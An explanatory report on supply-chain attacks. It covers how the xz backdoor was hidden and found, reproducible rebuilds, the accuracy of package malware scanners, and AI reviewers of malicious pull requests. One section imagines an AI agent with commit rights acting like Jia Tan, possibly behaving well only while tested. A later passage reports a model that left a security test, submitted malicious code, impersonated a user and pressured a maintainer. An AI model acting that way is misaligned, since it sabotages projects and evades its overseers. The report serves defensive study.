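Like many older projects, xz published its releases as archives that a maintainer prepared by hand. These archives normally contain files that the public Git repository lacks, because a tool called Autotools generates build scripts at release time so that users don't have to. The attacker put the harmful machine code in the repository, disguised as test data, and put the script that activated it only in the archive.

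When somebody built xz from the archive, the pieces came together in four steps:

1. An altered build script, build-to-host.m4, searched the source folder for a file with a particular marker. It found a test file that was supposed to be corrupt.
2. It swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores in that file. This made the file valid again, and it unpacked into a second script.
3. The second script unpacked another test file, discarded the filler between the useful stretches, undid a simple substitution code and ran the result.
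4. The resulting script checked that it was running on 64-bit x86 Linux, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. If so, it built the hidden machine code into liblzma.

When sshd loaded the library, the backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

| Part | In the repository | In the archive | What a comparison of the two would show |
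|---|---|---|---|
| Two test files with hidden code | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Altered build-to-host.m4 | No | Yes | An extra file |
| A feature that let the code run early, added in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Comparing the source with the release would have exposed the script, but it would also have listed many harmless files. Kekalainen's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* shows the differences for version 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025. Its archive has 16 .m4 files that are missing from the repository, including a genuine build-to-host.m4, as well as a generated script of 26,434 lines. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers such differences a feature because users then don't need the tools that generate the files.

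The comparison is much more useful if anyone can regenerate the archive. PostgreSQL, a database, has made its archives reproducible, so a distribution can build its own copy from the repository and compare it byte for byte with the official archive. This would immediately reveal an altered script. But maintainers have to set this up, which a malicious maintainer has no reason to do.

### If Debian had built from Git

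Days after the disclosure, Debian's developers discussed whether to stop relying on release archives. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that this would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have put the script in the repository too. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from Git than from archives, so more people have a chance to notice a problem there.

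Both points seem right. Jia Tan had the access to commit the script, and got another piece of sabotage into the repository, a stray dot at the start of a line in a build file. The dot silently disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Git lists Collin as the committer, so he may have looked at the change and missed the dot. Still, a commit is public, dated and permanent, and the attacker presumably had some reason to keep the script out of Git.

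An automated release pipeline would have had a similar effect, because without a handmade archive the attacker would have had to change the source or the workflow. As owner of the GitHub organisation, the attacker could have done either. The release's provenance would then have accurately pointed to a harmful commit, but somebody would still have had to recognise that it was harmful.

### What reviewers would have seen

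Kekalainen, a Debian developer, investigated whether a diligent packager could have caught the backdoor while importing the new version, and concluded that it was "not detectable with reasonable effort". Test files full of unreadable data are normal for a compression library. According to the folder's description, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of them by hand and no better source existed than the files themselves.

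The commit that added the files contained test data but no test code, which was a weaker clue than it looks. Kekalainen saw the missing code as a weakness in the commit, and Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use the files in any test. But Collin explains in his notes that the project's test script automatically picks up every matching file in the folder, so adding a file was enough to have it tested.

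The build script was also hard to judge, because Autotools scripts routinely assemble commands from fragments of text and run them, which would be alarming in most other code. According to Collin, even the commit that made Git ignore build-to-host.m4 was correct, because the tools generate that file along with several others. Kekalainen found one small oddity in the file. Its first line had the serial number 30, while genuine copies had numbers such as 3 or 5. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to know the usual numbers or compare the file with copies in other packages.

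### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating a performance problem, not while reviewing xz. Logins through sshd were using a lot of processor time on a test version of Debian, and he had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects mistakes in how programs use memory. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed and traced the delay to the backdoor, which was slowly searching sshd's internal tables for the function it was meant to replace. He first assumed that somebody had compromised Debian's package, but then he found the same code in the official release.

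Both clues came from how the software behaved when it ran. Neither provenance nor reading the code had alerted anyone, although Freund needed to read the code to understand what he had found.

One of these clues had been available for weeks: users of Red Hat's distributions began seeing Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan responded as a maintainer would. On 8 March, Jia Tan committed a fake fix as a distraction. The next day they fixed the errors by replacing the two test files, and explained that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. People had no reason to doubt the maintainer's explanation, so Jia Tan could hide the problem in a way that an outsider with a stolen password could hardly have managed.

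Freund notified Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release, so even a month's cooldown would have let version 5.6.0 through. The damage was limited because distributions test new software for much longer than a month before it reaches most users, and the backdoor had mostly got into their pre-release versions. The attacker tried to shorten the wait. Jia Tan wrote privately to a Fedora developer about adopting the new version, and a "Hans Jansen", who had contributed the 2023 feature that the backdoor relied on, reappeared to ask Debian to update.

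### Building the package again

Another way to check a release is to have somebody else build it from the published source and compare the result with the released file. This works best if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file, because any difference then needs an explanation.

Whether an independent rebuild would have exposed the xz backdoor depends on which source the second builder uses. In the 2026 talk *oss rebuild observability*, Suozzo points out that the backdoored Debian package was fully reproducible. Anyone who started from the same release archive would have built the same backdoor and reported a perfect match.

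In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built xz twice on NixOS, another Linux distribution, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the copy that GitHub generates from the repository, then compared the two libraries. For the backdoored release, they were identical, because the hidden script inserted the backdoor only in Debian or RPM builds. When Malka set the variable that the script checked, the libraries differed. The one built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained an extra function known to belong to the backdoor.

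So the method can catch this kind of attack only if the rebuild resembles the builds the attacker targets. Malka knew which variable to set because others had already analyzed the backdoor. The comparison also assumes that the build tools are uncompromised. NixOS uses xz itself to unpack the source of other tools, so a sophisticated enough backdoor could in theory tamper with the second build and make the results match.

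### Google's OSS Rebuild

OSS Rebuild, which a team at Google announced in July 2025, does this kind of checking at scale. It works out how a package was probably built, rebuilds it from the public source and compares the result with the copy on the registry, ignoring harmless differences such as compression settings. If they match, it publishes a signed attestation that meets SLSA Level 3, with no work required from the maintainers. Suozzo (2025) writes in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the system will not attest to a package containing code absent from the public source. It should therefore not attest to the first malicious Ultralytics releases or the TanStack ones, whose harmful code never reached the main source.

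Google's *OSS Rebuild* began with npm, PyPI and the Rust registry, and has since added Ruby packages and Debian. At launch it covered thousands of packages, a tiny fraction of the millions on npm alone. According to its project page, it rebuilds only the most popular packages and is not an officially supported Google product.

How often an honest package matches its rebuild depends heavily on how the two are compared. *No Snake Oil* (2026) examined 5,908 PyPI releases that OSS Rebuild had rebuilt and found that only 1,131 (19.1%) were identical to the published file. An alarm triggered by any difference would have flagged four releases in five. But in a subset of 5,066 releases, the Python source code in the rebuilt and published packages was equivalent 93.8% of the time. That leaves about 300 releases to explain, far fewer than under the stricter test, but still a lot if nearly all of them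 are harmless.

A missing attestation is also hard to interpret, because OSS Rebuild may not have tried the package, may have failed to build it, or may have found a real discrepancy. On PyPI, people who reproduce a package have no way to report this to the registry. *this week in package management* (2026) lists this among three gaps identified by the Python developer Brett Cannon. Another is that packages do not record where their source is located.

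If a rebuild matches the published package, the package corresponds to a particular source and set of build steps, with nothing else added. If Jia Tan had committed the build script to Git, a rebuild would have matched, and both copies would have contained the backdoor.

Suozzo's team therefore also records which programs run during a build, which files they open and what they download. In the backdoored xz build, the number of test files read went from zero to three, although the tests were switched off. A basic text tool also wrote an object file, which normally only a compiler does. These signs would remain even if every part of the backdoor were in the repository. Suozzo admits that rules for catching such signs are easier to think of with hindsight, and that at scale it is hard to separate the bad from the merely objectionable. The talk gives no false alarm rate.

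### An AI agent in Jia Tan's place

An AI agent with legitimate rights and harmful aims would resemble Jia Tan in the ways that matter to a provenance check. Its identity would be valid, its signatures would verify, and its earlier work might be good. It could also build a record much faster than Jia Tan did. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models make it easy to produce believable routine contributions. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were routine fixes to documentation and translations. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that the person submitting them does not gain unearned trust. This helps against a person who uses a model to build a reputation, but it helps less against an agent whose owner gives it commit rights on the first day.

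The comparison with an AI agent is weaker once somebody becomes suspicious. Nobody could make Jia Tan repeat the work under observation, and Collin had to judge nearly three years of commits mostly from the commits themselves. An operator can log an agent's instructions, everything it read and every command it ran. The log would show a script being packed into a "corrupt" test file, which the finished file does not reveal.

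The operator could also rerun the agent from the same starting point, changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent had added a strange test file after reading a bug report. If the file no longer appeared when the operator removed the report, instructions planted in the report would be the likely cause. If the file still appeared, the operator would have reason to suspect the model or its standing instructions.

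Such a test requires the same version of the model and copies of whatever the agent read at the time. Models also vary from run to run, so one harmless repeat proves little, and an agent that could tell it was being tested might behave well during the test. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Someone also needs a reason to open it, and for more than a month after version 5.6.0 came out, nothing about the two test files gave anyone a reason to investigate.

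## How well automated scanners recognise malicious packages by their content

Most malicious packages are much cruder than the xz backdoor, which got past people who knew the code well. Many are new packages that strangers upload and wait for people to install. Automated scanners look for this kind of malware. Guo and colleagues tested 11 such tools for npm, in 16 variants.

### The test collection and the results

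The collection has 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 packages, nearly all from 2021 to 2025. The researchers took them from five academic datasets and security advisories, and recovered many deleted packages from mirrors of the registry. The harmless samples are the latest versions of 7,288 heavily downloaded packages. Popular packages are larger and more varied than average and set off more false alarms, so they are a demanding test.

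GuardDog and OSSGadget were the scanners that pointed the experts to suspicious lines. This may favour those two tools, because the experts were less likely to confirm malicious packages that neither tool flags. The collection contains only 68 such packages.

The false alarm rates below follow from the study's package counts and precision figures (precision is the share of alerts that are correct).

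| Tool | Main method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Rules | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Rules | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace data | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Rules that trace data | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Packj, with a sandbox | Observed behaviour | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| MalPacDetector, best version | Machine learning | 73.8% | 1.3% |
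| SAP, random forest version | Machine learning | 66.3% | 0.07% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieved reports | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Fifteen of the 16 variants classify packages as malicious or harmless, with a median detection rate of about 74% and a median false alarm rate of about 1.5%. The remaining tool, EMPHunter, ranks packages by how unusual their install scripts are. When the researchers mixed one malicious package with 111 harmless ones, EMPHunter ranked the malicious one first 49% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time. It only works on malware that has an install script.

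### Why some tools do better

Packj flags every package that uses any of 56 JavaScript functions that can do something sensitive, such as starting another program. This catches nearly all malware but also flags most useful software. OSSGadget matches the names of download commands even in comments and README files, where they can't do anything. Running the code in a sandbox only reduced Packj's false alarms from 6,234 to 4,656.

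GuardDog requires more evidence. It traces whether sensitive data reaches the network, and it has a list of install scripts known to be harmless. GENIE is stricter still and requires several kinds of system information to flow to the same web request. Its alarms are almost always correct, but it misses more than half of the malware.

The machine-learning tools depend heavily on what their developers chose to measure. SAP's developers trained it on 102 samples, and 65% of its 140 measurements just count types of file. Two measurements meant to indicate malware were higher in harmless packages. MalPacDetector uses 24 yes-or-no features related to security and performed about equally well with three learning algorithms.

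Some of these tools also did worse on newer malware. SAP's decision-tree version caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023, and ProfMal fell from 90% to 66%. Guo and colleagues found that the malware had become simpler. A package that runs one short command has few features that a statistical model can use to distinguish it from an ordinary package.

The two language-model tools differ most, although both ran on GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI has the model judge the code from its own knowledge and then challenge its first conclusions, a step that often made it drop a correct detection. SocketAI also reads only a limited number of files per package. IntelGuard retrieves similar cases from a knowledge base built from over 8,000 reports on earlier attacks, and the model compares the code with them.

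The researchers attribute the whole gap to how each tool supplies the model with evidence. That is probably the main reason, but the comparison has two weaknesses. They had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, so Socket's commercial service may do better. The test collection draws on public advisories, so IntelGuard's reports may describe some of the same attacks. They don't report checking for this overlap, so IntelGuard may do less well on malware that nobody has written about yet.

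About 80% of the malicious packages were not disguised. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm's lack of mandatory scanning before publication, which has since changed. Install scripts, which 72% of the malware used, are also off by default in npm 12. Attackers now have reasons to disguise more packages and rely less on install scripts, so these detection rates may be too optimistic for future malware. More disguise does not always help attackers, though. More tools caught packages that combined four or more disguise techniques than packages that combined two or three, because heavy disguise looks suspicious in itself.

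### When one release in 10,000 is malicious

Because 47% of the test collection is malicious, a scanner's alerts are correct far more often there than on a live registry.

Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 releases, it flags the malicious one nine times in ten, and it flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. That makes about 101 alerts, of which on average 0.9 is correct. In general, if *b* is the share of releases that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

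*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The next table applies the study's own rates to a million releases, 100 of them malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious releases flagged | Harmless releases flagged | Alerts per malicious release found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| IntelGuard | 94 | 14,800 | 159 |
| GuardDog | 90 | 24,600 | 274 |
| SAP, random forest version | 66 | 700 | 12 |
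| Packj, without running the code | 99 | 855,000 | 8,700 |

SAP looks best in the last column, but its false alarm rate is based on about five packages, and it misses a third of the malware.

A rate of one malicious package in 10,000 is realistic for attacks on established packages but too low for npm as a whole. GitHub reports that hundreds of the more than 30,000 packages published on npm each day are malicious, or roughly one in 100. At that rate, about 39% of IntelGuard's alerts would be correct. Attacks on established packages are much rarer. The 4,229 malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's census come to about 3.3 a day, or roughly one in 9,000 of everything published on npm. An alert about a new version of a well-known library is therefore much less likely to be correct than one about a new package from an unknown publisher.

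In April 2026, GitHub said it has a person confirm each detection because even a 1% false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of honest releases a day. IntelGuard would wrongly flag about 440 a day. Reviewing those would take around 16 hours of work a day at the pace of the experts who checked the test collection. A company of GitHub's size can pay for that work, but it could hardly block 440 honest releases a day without review.

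GitHub did not say in its announcement whether a person confirms a detection before npm blocks a release. OpenSourceMalware argues that npm must have given up human review when it began scanning packages before publication instead of after, because nobody could review hundreds of packages within the promised five minutes. That doesn't quite follow, because npm can hold a suspicious release for longer.

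### Scanners on live registries

Researchers can set scanners to raise far fewer alarms when running them on a live registry. The scanner described in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages that its developers collected from PyPI over about five weeks, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Its false alarm rate was about 0.05%, some 30 times lower than IntelGuard's on the benchmark. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demos that people had uploaded as tests, and six were pranks.

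The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) has an adjustable false alarm rate. The researchers set it to 0.1% for a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, and it found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day. For a company that used 1,596 packages, they set it to 10%, and the security team got only 1.24 false alarms a day. A 10% rate would overwhelm a registry, but a company can handle it because it has far fewer releases to check.

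These trials don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how much malware the scanners missed. *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (Haught, 2025) reports that the systems at RubyGems, the Ruby language's package registry, find 70–80% of the packages it ultimately removes. The true detection rate can't be higher and may be much lower, because the total excludes malware that nobody found.

RubyGems also shows how much manual review a registry may accept. According to Haught's *How RubyGems.org Protects Our Community's Critical OSS Infrastructure*, a member of the security team checks each flagged package, and about 95% of them prove to be legitimate. This is manageable because the registry removes only about one malicious or spam package a week. It also rescans old packages whenever its detection improves, and in 2025 this uncovered a group of packages that stole social media passwords.

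### Combining two alarms

A registry with two scanners can flag a release when either one raises an alarm, or only when both do. Guo and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of tools. The table shows the results for GuardDog and IntelGuard, again with 100 malicious releases in a million.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Malicious releases flagged | Harmless releases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
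| GuardDog alone | 89.9% | 2.5% | 90 | 24,600 |
| IntelGuard alone | 93.8% | 1.5% | 94 | 14,800 |
| Either | 97.4% | 3.5% | 97 | 35,400 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.4% | 86 | 4,000 |
| Both, if the alarms were independent | 84.4% | 0.04% | 84 | 360 |

The last row comes from multiplying the two tools' rates. This is correct only if the alarms are independent, meaning that an alarm from one tool doesn't make an alarm from the other more likely, either among harmless packages or among malicious ones. These tools' alarms are not independent, since multiplying predicts that both tools would flag about three of the 7,288 harmless packages, but both flagged about 29. A harmless package with an odd install script can look suspicious to both tools for the same reason.

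The error matters a lot when attacks are rare. If the alarms were independent, about one in five double alarms would be a real attack, but with the measured rates, about one in 47 is.

The tools also tend to miss the same malware. If their misses were independent, about 40 of the 6,420 malicious packages would escape both, but about 166 did. Adding a second scanner therefore helps less than the separate miss rates suggest, and a poor one can add many false alarms. If a registry that used GuardDog also flagged everything that Packj's rules did, it would catch 665 more of the malicious packages in the collection but flag 6,015 more harmless ones.

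Language models are expensive to run on every release, so Guo and colleagues suggest screening all packages with a fast tool and running the model only on those it flags. GuardDog takes 2.6 seconds per package, so one machine could screen 30,000 in about 21 hours. But this has the same effect as the "both" rule, because the model never checks malware that GuardDog misses. The detection rate is therefore 86%, compared with 94% for IntelGuard.

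A provenance rule and a content scanner should be closer to independent, because their false alarms mostly have different causes. For example, a fix published by hand can trigger the provenance rule, while an unusual install script can trigger the scanner. pnpm's rule refused 0.46% of honest releases and flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions in the npm census. If its alarms were independent of IntelGuard's, flagging only the releases that triggered both would produce about 70 false alarms per million releases, and around one alert in seven would be real. But this would catch at most 12 of the 100 attacks, and none that came through the project's own pipeline. Flagging releases that triggered either one would catch at least 94, with about 19,400 false alarms.

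These figures suggest blocking a release automatically when both signals raise an alarm and sending it to a reviewer when only one does. They are only a guide, because nobody seems to have measured how often both signals give false alarms on the same release. A project reorganising its releases might well set off both by publishing one by hand and adding a new install script at the same time.

### Attacks on established packages

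The benchmark is less informative about hijacked packages such as axios. Guo and colleagues break the malware down by behaviour, disguise and year, but not by whether the package was once legitimate. None of the 11 tools compares a release with the previous one. Three of the 22 detectors in the study's overview use code differences or update history as evidence, but none of the three was available to test.

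Comparing versions should help most with established packages, because nearly all of the code is already familiar. In March 2026, attackers added 74 lines to one file of telnyx, a Python library for a communications service. Desimone used the difference between the clean and malicious versions to develop the monitor that caught axios 0.30.4. The monitor ran on a laptop with a fast, cheap model and handled dozens of releases an hour.

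Comparing the text of two versions, as Desimone's tool does, should fit easily into npm's five-minute scan, but GitHub hasn't said whether npm's scanner does this.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the best timing data from a registry operator. It covers telnyx and litellm (a library for calling language models). Neither project had earlier attestations for a provenance rule to compare against.

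| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

The first report is when somebody told PyPI, so a scanner may have raised an alarm earlier. In the axios attack, Socket's scanner raised one within seven minutes. People downloaded the malicious litellm versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them.

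PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically because it gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, but the quarantine took longer than its response to litellm. Both responses were fairly quick for PyPI, which in 2025 handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025).

npm's scan before publication ought to shorten the exposure, but it has not stopped every attack on established packages. About a week after the announcement, a worm infected over 1,300 npm packages, including some popular ones, as reported in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. GitHub gave no start date for the scan, so it may not have covered all of these. A month after the announcement, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026)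 reports that all ten had valid provenance.

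## How well AI reviewers catch malicious changes before they are merged

Package scanners examine published code. A project has an earlier chance to stop a harmful change while it is still a pull request, a proposed change that enters the main code only if someone with the necessary rights approves and merges it. If the author is compromised, this review may be the last check that can help, because the release's provenance will look normal.

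The reviewer of a pull request mainly sees the difference between the old code and the new, which makes obvious malware easier to spot. But an attacker can compromise the finished program without malware, sometimes just by leaving out one permission check. Whether that check is necessary may depend on code in files that the change doesn't touch, and a scanner has no line to flag when a check is missing.

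### Resuming somebody else's run

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a real example from an automation platform. The platform can pause a run until a person makes a decision, and a pull request added a new way to resume a paused run:

1. A user sends a request that contains the identifier of a run.
2. The platform checks that the user has access to the project named in the request's web address.
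3. It looks up the saved run by its identifier and resumes it.

The lookup code, which the pull request left unchanged, finds a run by its identifier alone, and nothing checks that the run belongs to the project. A user with the identifier of a run in another project could read that run's saved conversation and supply the decision it was waiting for. A reviewer has to open the lookup code and look for what it fails to check to notice this. A similar lookup elsewhere in the repository does check the owner, which is good evidence that this one should too.

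CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the pull request, but for an unrelated problem with how the web page displayed secrets. An attacker could fix the display and resubmit, which would remove the objection but leave the flaw in place.

Such a block still has some value because it delays the merge and may prompt a person to look more closely. But a reviewer that objected to nearly everything would also block most attacks, so counting blocks can't show whether a reviewer recognises the danger.

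### The MalPR-Bench test

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, MalPR-Bench, that scores a reviewer's verdict and the reason for it separately. It contains 89 malicious and 50 harmless pull requests from 44 repositories. For each malicious one, they fixed in advance which flaw a review should name and what evidence in the code establishes it. A decision to block counts as right for the right reason only if the review names that flaw and supports it with the correct evidence. Two language models proposed grades for the reasons, and people settled the models' disagreements and spot-checked the other grades.

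These changes are called "malicious" because of the role they play in the test. The researchers made about half of them by partly removing or reversing published security fixes. They took the rest from incomplete fixes in project histories and from flaws they had discovered in production code. The benchmark measures how well reviewers spot vulnerabilities that an attacker might plant, but provides little evidence of how well they catch malware. The threat model does cover hijacked accounts and agent-written changes, and a planted vulnerability can look exactly like an honest mistake.

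The researchers used 14 of the malicious changes to develop their own reviewer, PRGuard, and ran it on the rest with two language models. The table leaves out 12 changes that PRGuard had found.

| PRGuard's model | Malicious changes blocked, of 63 | Flaw correctly named | Blocked for the right reason | Harmless changes blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 54 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 | 52 | 44 | 4 |

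With both models, PRGuard reported some flaws without blocking the changes that contained them, because it blocks a change only when it rates the evidence as complete. A person reading the review would still benefit, but an automatic gate would let these changes through.

These totals somewhat overstate how well PRGuard performs. In 37 of the 63 changes, the pull request visibly removes a protection, and both versions named the flaw in all 37. Of the other 26, the two versions blocked 17 and 16 respectively, but only 15 and 11 of those for the right reason.

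The false alarm rates of 10% and 8% would be far too high for automatic blocking if attacks are as rare among pull requests as among package releases. But each harmless change in the test is a complete security fix that closely resembles its malicious counterpart, so ordinary changes might set off fewer alarms.

The verdict also depends partly on chance. When the researchers reran the reviews of 44 of the malicious changes, the decision on whether to block differed in 8 cases with GPT-5.5 and 11 with DeepSeek.

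### What PRGuard does differently

A simple AI reviewer reads the changed lines and gives an opinion. PRGuard divides the work so that the model's first guess doesn't determine which code it looks at:

1. A fixed program collects related code, such as the functions that call the changed code and similar functions elsewhere.
2. The model describes what the change does, without yet suggesting a flaw.
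3. PRGuard compares this description with 21 known kinds of mistake and fetches further code that each match makes relevant.
4. The model proposes specific flaws.
5. In a separate step, the model tests each proposal against the code. It must find support for every link in the argument, including that an attacker can reach the flaw.
6. A fixed rule blocks the change if at least one proposal passes, and the model writes up the reasons.

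The researchers compared this procedure with a simpler version that received only the changed lines. On 19 changes from project histories, the full procedure raised the number of reviews with adequate evidence from 6 to 12 with GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 10 with DeepSeek. The number that named the right flaw rose less, from 13 to 14 with GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 12 with DeepSeek. So the procedure mostly improved the evidence for flaws the models could already identify. It affected the verdict more when the flaw was a missing check. On 12 such changes, the simpler version blocked one with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek, while the full procedure blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which step matters most.

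An AI reviewer with access to the whole repository can still fail to identify the flaw in a malicious change. In one test, a Codex agent reviewed seven malicious changes twice each and could search the repository freely. For three of the changes, the decisive evidence was in similar code that had no direct link to the change. The agent blocked these three in four of six attempts but never identified the right flaw.

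Chen and colleagues also compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit on 31 changes and report that PRGuard, using DeepSeek, named 1.38 times as many of the flaws. But this lead comes entirely from the 12 flaws that PRGuard had originally discovered.

| | 19 changes from project histories: blocked | For the right reason | 12 flaws PRGuard discovered: blocked | For the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
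| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

PRGuard had discovered the 12 flaws using GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek, but with the same procedure for gathering evidence, so they are probably the kind of flaw it is good at finding. On the other 19 changes, CodeRabbit did slightly better. Six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks in the last group missed the real flaw, so the study is convincing that counting blocks is a weak measure. It is much less convincing about which reviewer is better.

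PRGuard reviewed about 80 changes that the researchers had selected from project histories and blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of these as vulnerabilities and demonstrated working attacks for 12.

In a different test, reported in *CyberDual* (2026), newer models caught most planted attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%. Here too, a model could reject a malicious change for the wrong reason. In 79% of its misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but repaired the wrong part of the code, so the attack still worked.

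### Human reviewers have more to read

Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them, which weakens human review as a backstop. According to GitHub figures that Chen and colleagues cite, developers were merging nearly 130 million pull requests a month by August 2026. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year and lines of code per change rose 106%.

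*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how code review changes when AI increases the number of pull requests. It covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

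The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence about attacks, because developers only undo the harm they notice, and the two malicious xz releases went unnoticed for weeks.

Evidence on how long people spend reviewing AI-written changes is mixed. At this company, these changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests spent less time in review and attracted fewer comments, even per changed line. The difference may come from the setting, since developers at a company have to deal with their colleagues' changes, while volunteers can ignore a stranger's.

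Volunteers used to treat the work behind a pull request as a sign of commitment. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes how that sign became unreliable at DataFusion, an open-source project for querying data. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb had felt the project owed every contributor a careful review, but found this impossible once writing a change took far less effort than reviewing it.

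In many cases, no person reviews the change independently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, 58% were reviewed only by agents and 8% only by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent. The person who gave an agent its task can also approve the result, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that it is unclear whether this counts as independent review. That person's approval is a useful check if an attacker has hijacked the agent, but it gives no protection if the attacker controls the person's account.

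Human reviewers miss security problems in agents' code. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), projects often merged agents' security patches that contained familiar weaknesses, such as command injection, while rejecting others over minor issues. But none of these studies planted harmful changes and counted how many of them people missed, so there is no human detection rate to compare with the AI reviewers' figures.

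Human reviewers have stopped at least one real attack. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test environment and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. WorkOS, a software company, reports that the agent also registered a second account, posed as another user and urged the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer resisted the same kind of social pressure that had worked in the xz attack and closed the pull request. Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, stresses that no automated control stopped the attack. A good AI reviewer might still have rejected the change.

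### The case for replacing human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring a person to inspect every change, because agents can already find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to colleagues, at lower cost and without getting tired. Monperrus thinks the worst arrangement is for agents to write code that people must review, because the queue keeps growing and tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which somebody is legally responsible.

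He and colleagues' study of one company supports the part about tired reviewers. As the workload grew, the typical reviewer submitted about as many reviews with comments as before, but roughly twice as many approvals without comments. Some of the extra approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it is hard to believe that most did.

The claim that agents can take over review is weaker. Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, yet PRGuard's verdict changed in up to a quarter of the repeated cases. AI review also may not reduce the burden on people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review.

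Monperrus's proposal to let agents review routine changes also depends on knowing which changes are routine. An attacker would try to make a harmful change look like an ordinary bug fix, and the automation platform's flaw was part of a normal new feature.

### When the writer and reviewer share a model

Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewer built on the same model as the writer may overlook the mistakes that model tends to make. This arrangement is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey in which 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written.

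Models can catch many of their own mistakes when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 provably vulnerable pieces of their own code, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The 19 misses don't prove that models have a blind spot for their own code, because a different model might also have found those cases difficult.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models, using 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair's reports also overlapped less. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer, not just a different one.

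A different reviewer can also make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and correct solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

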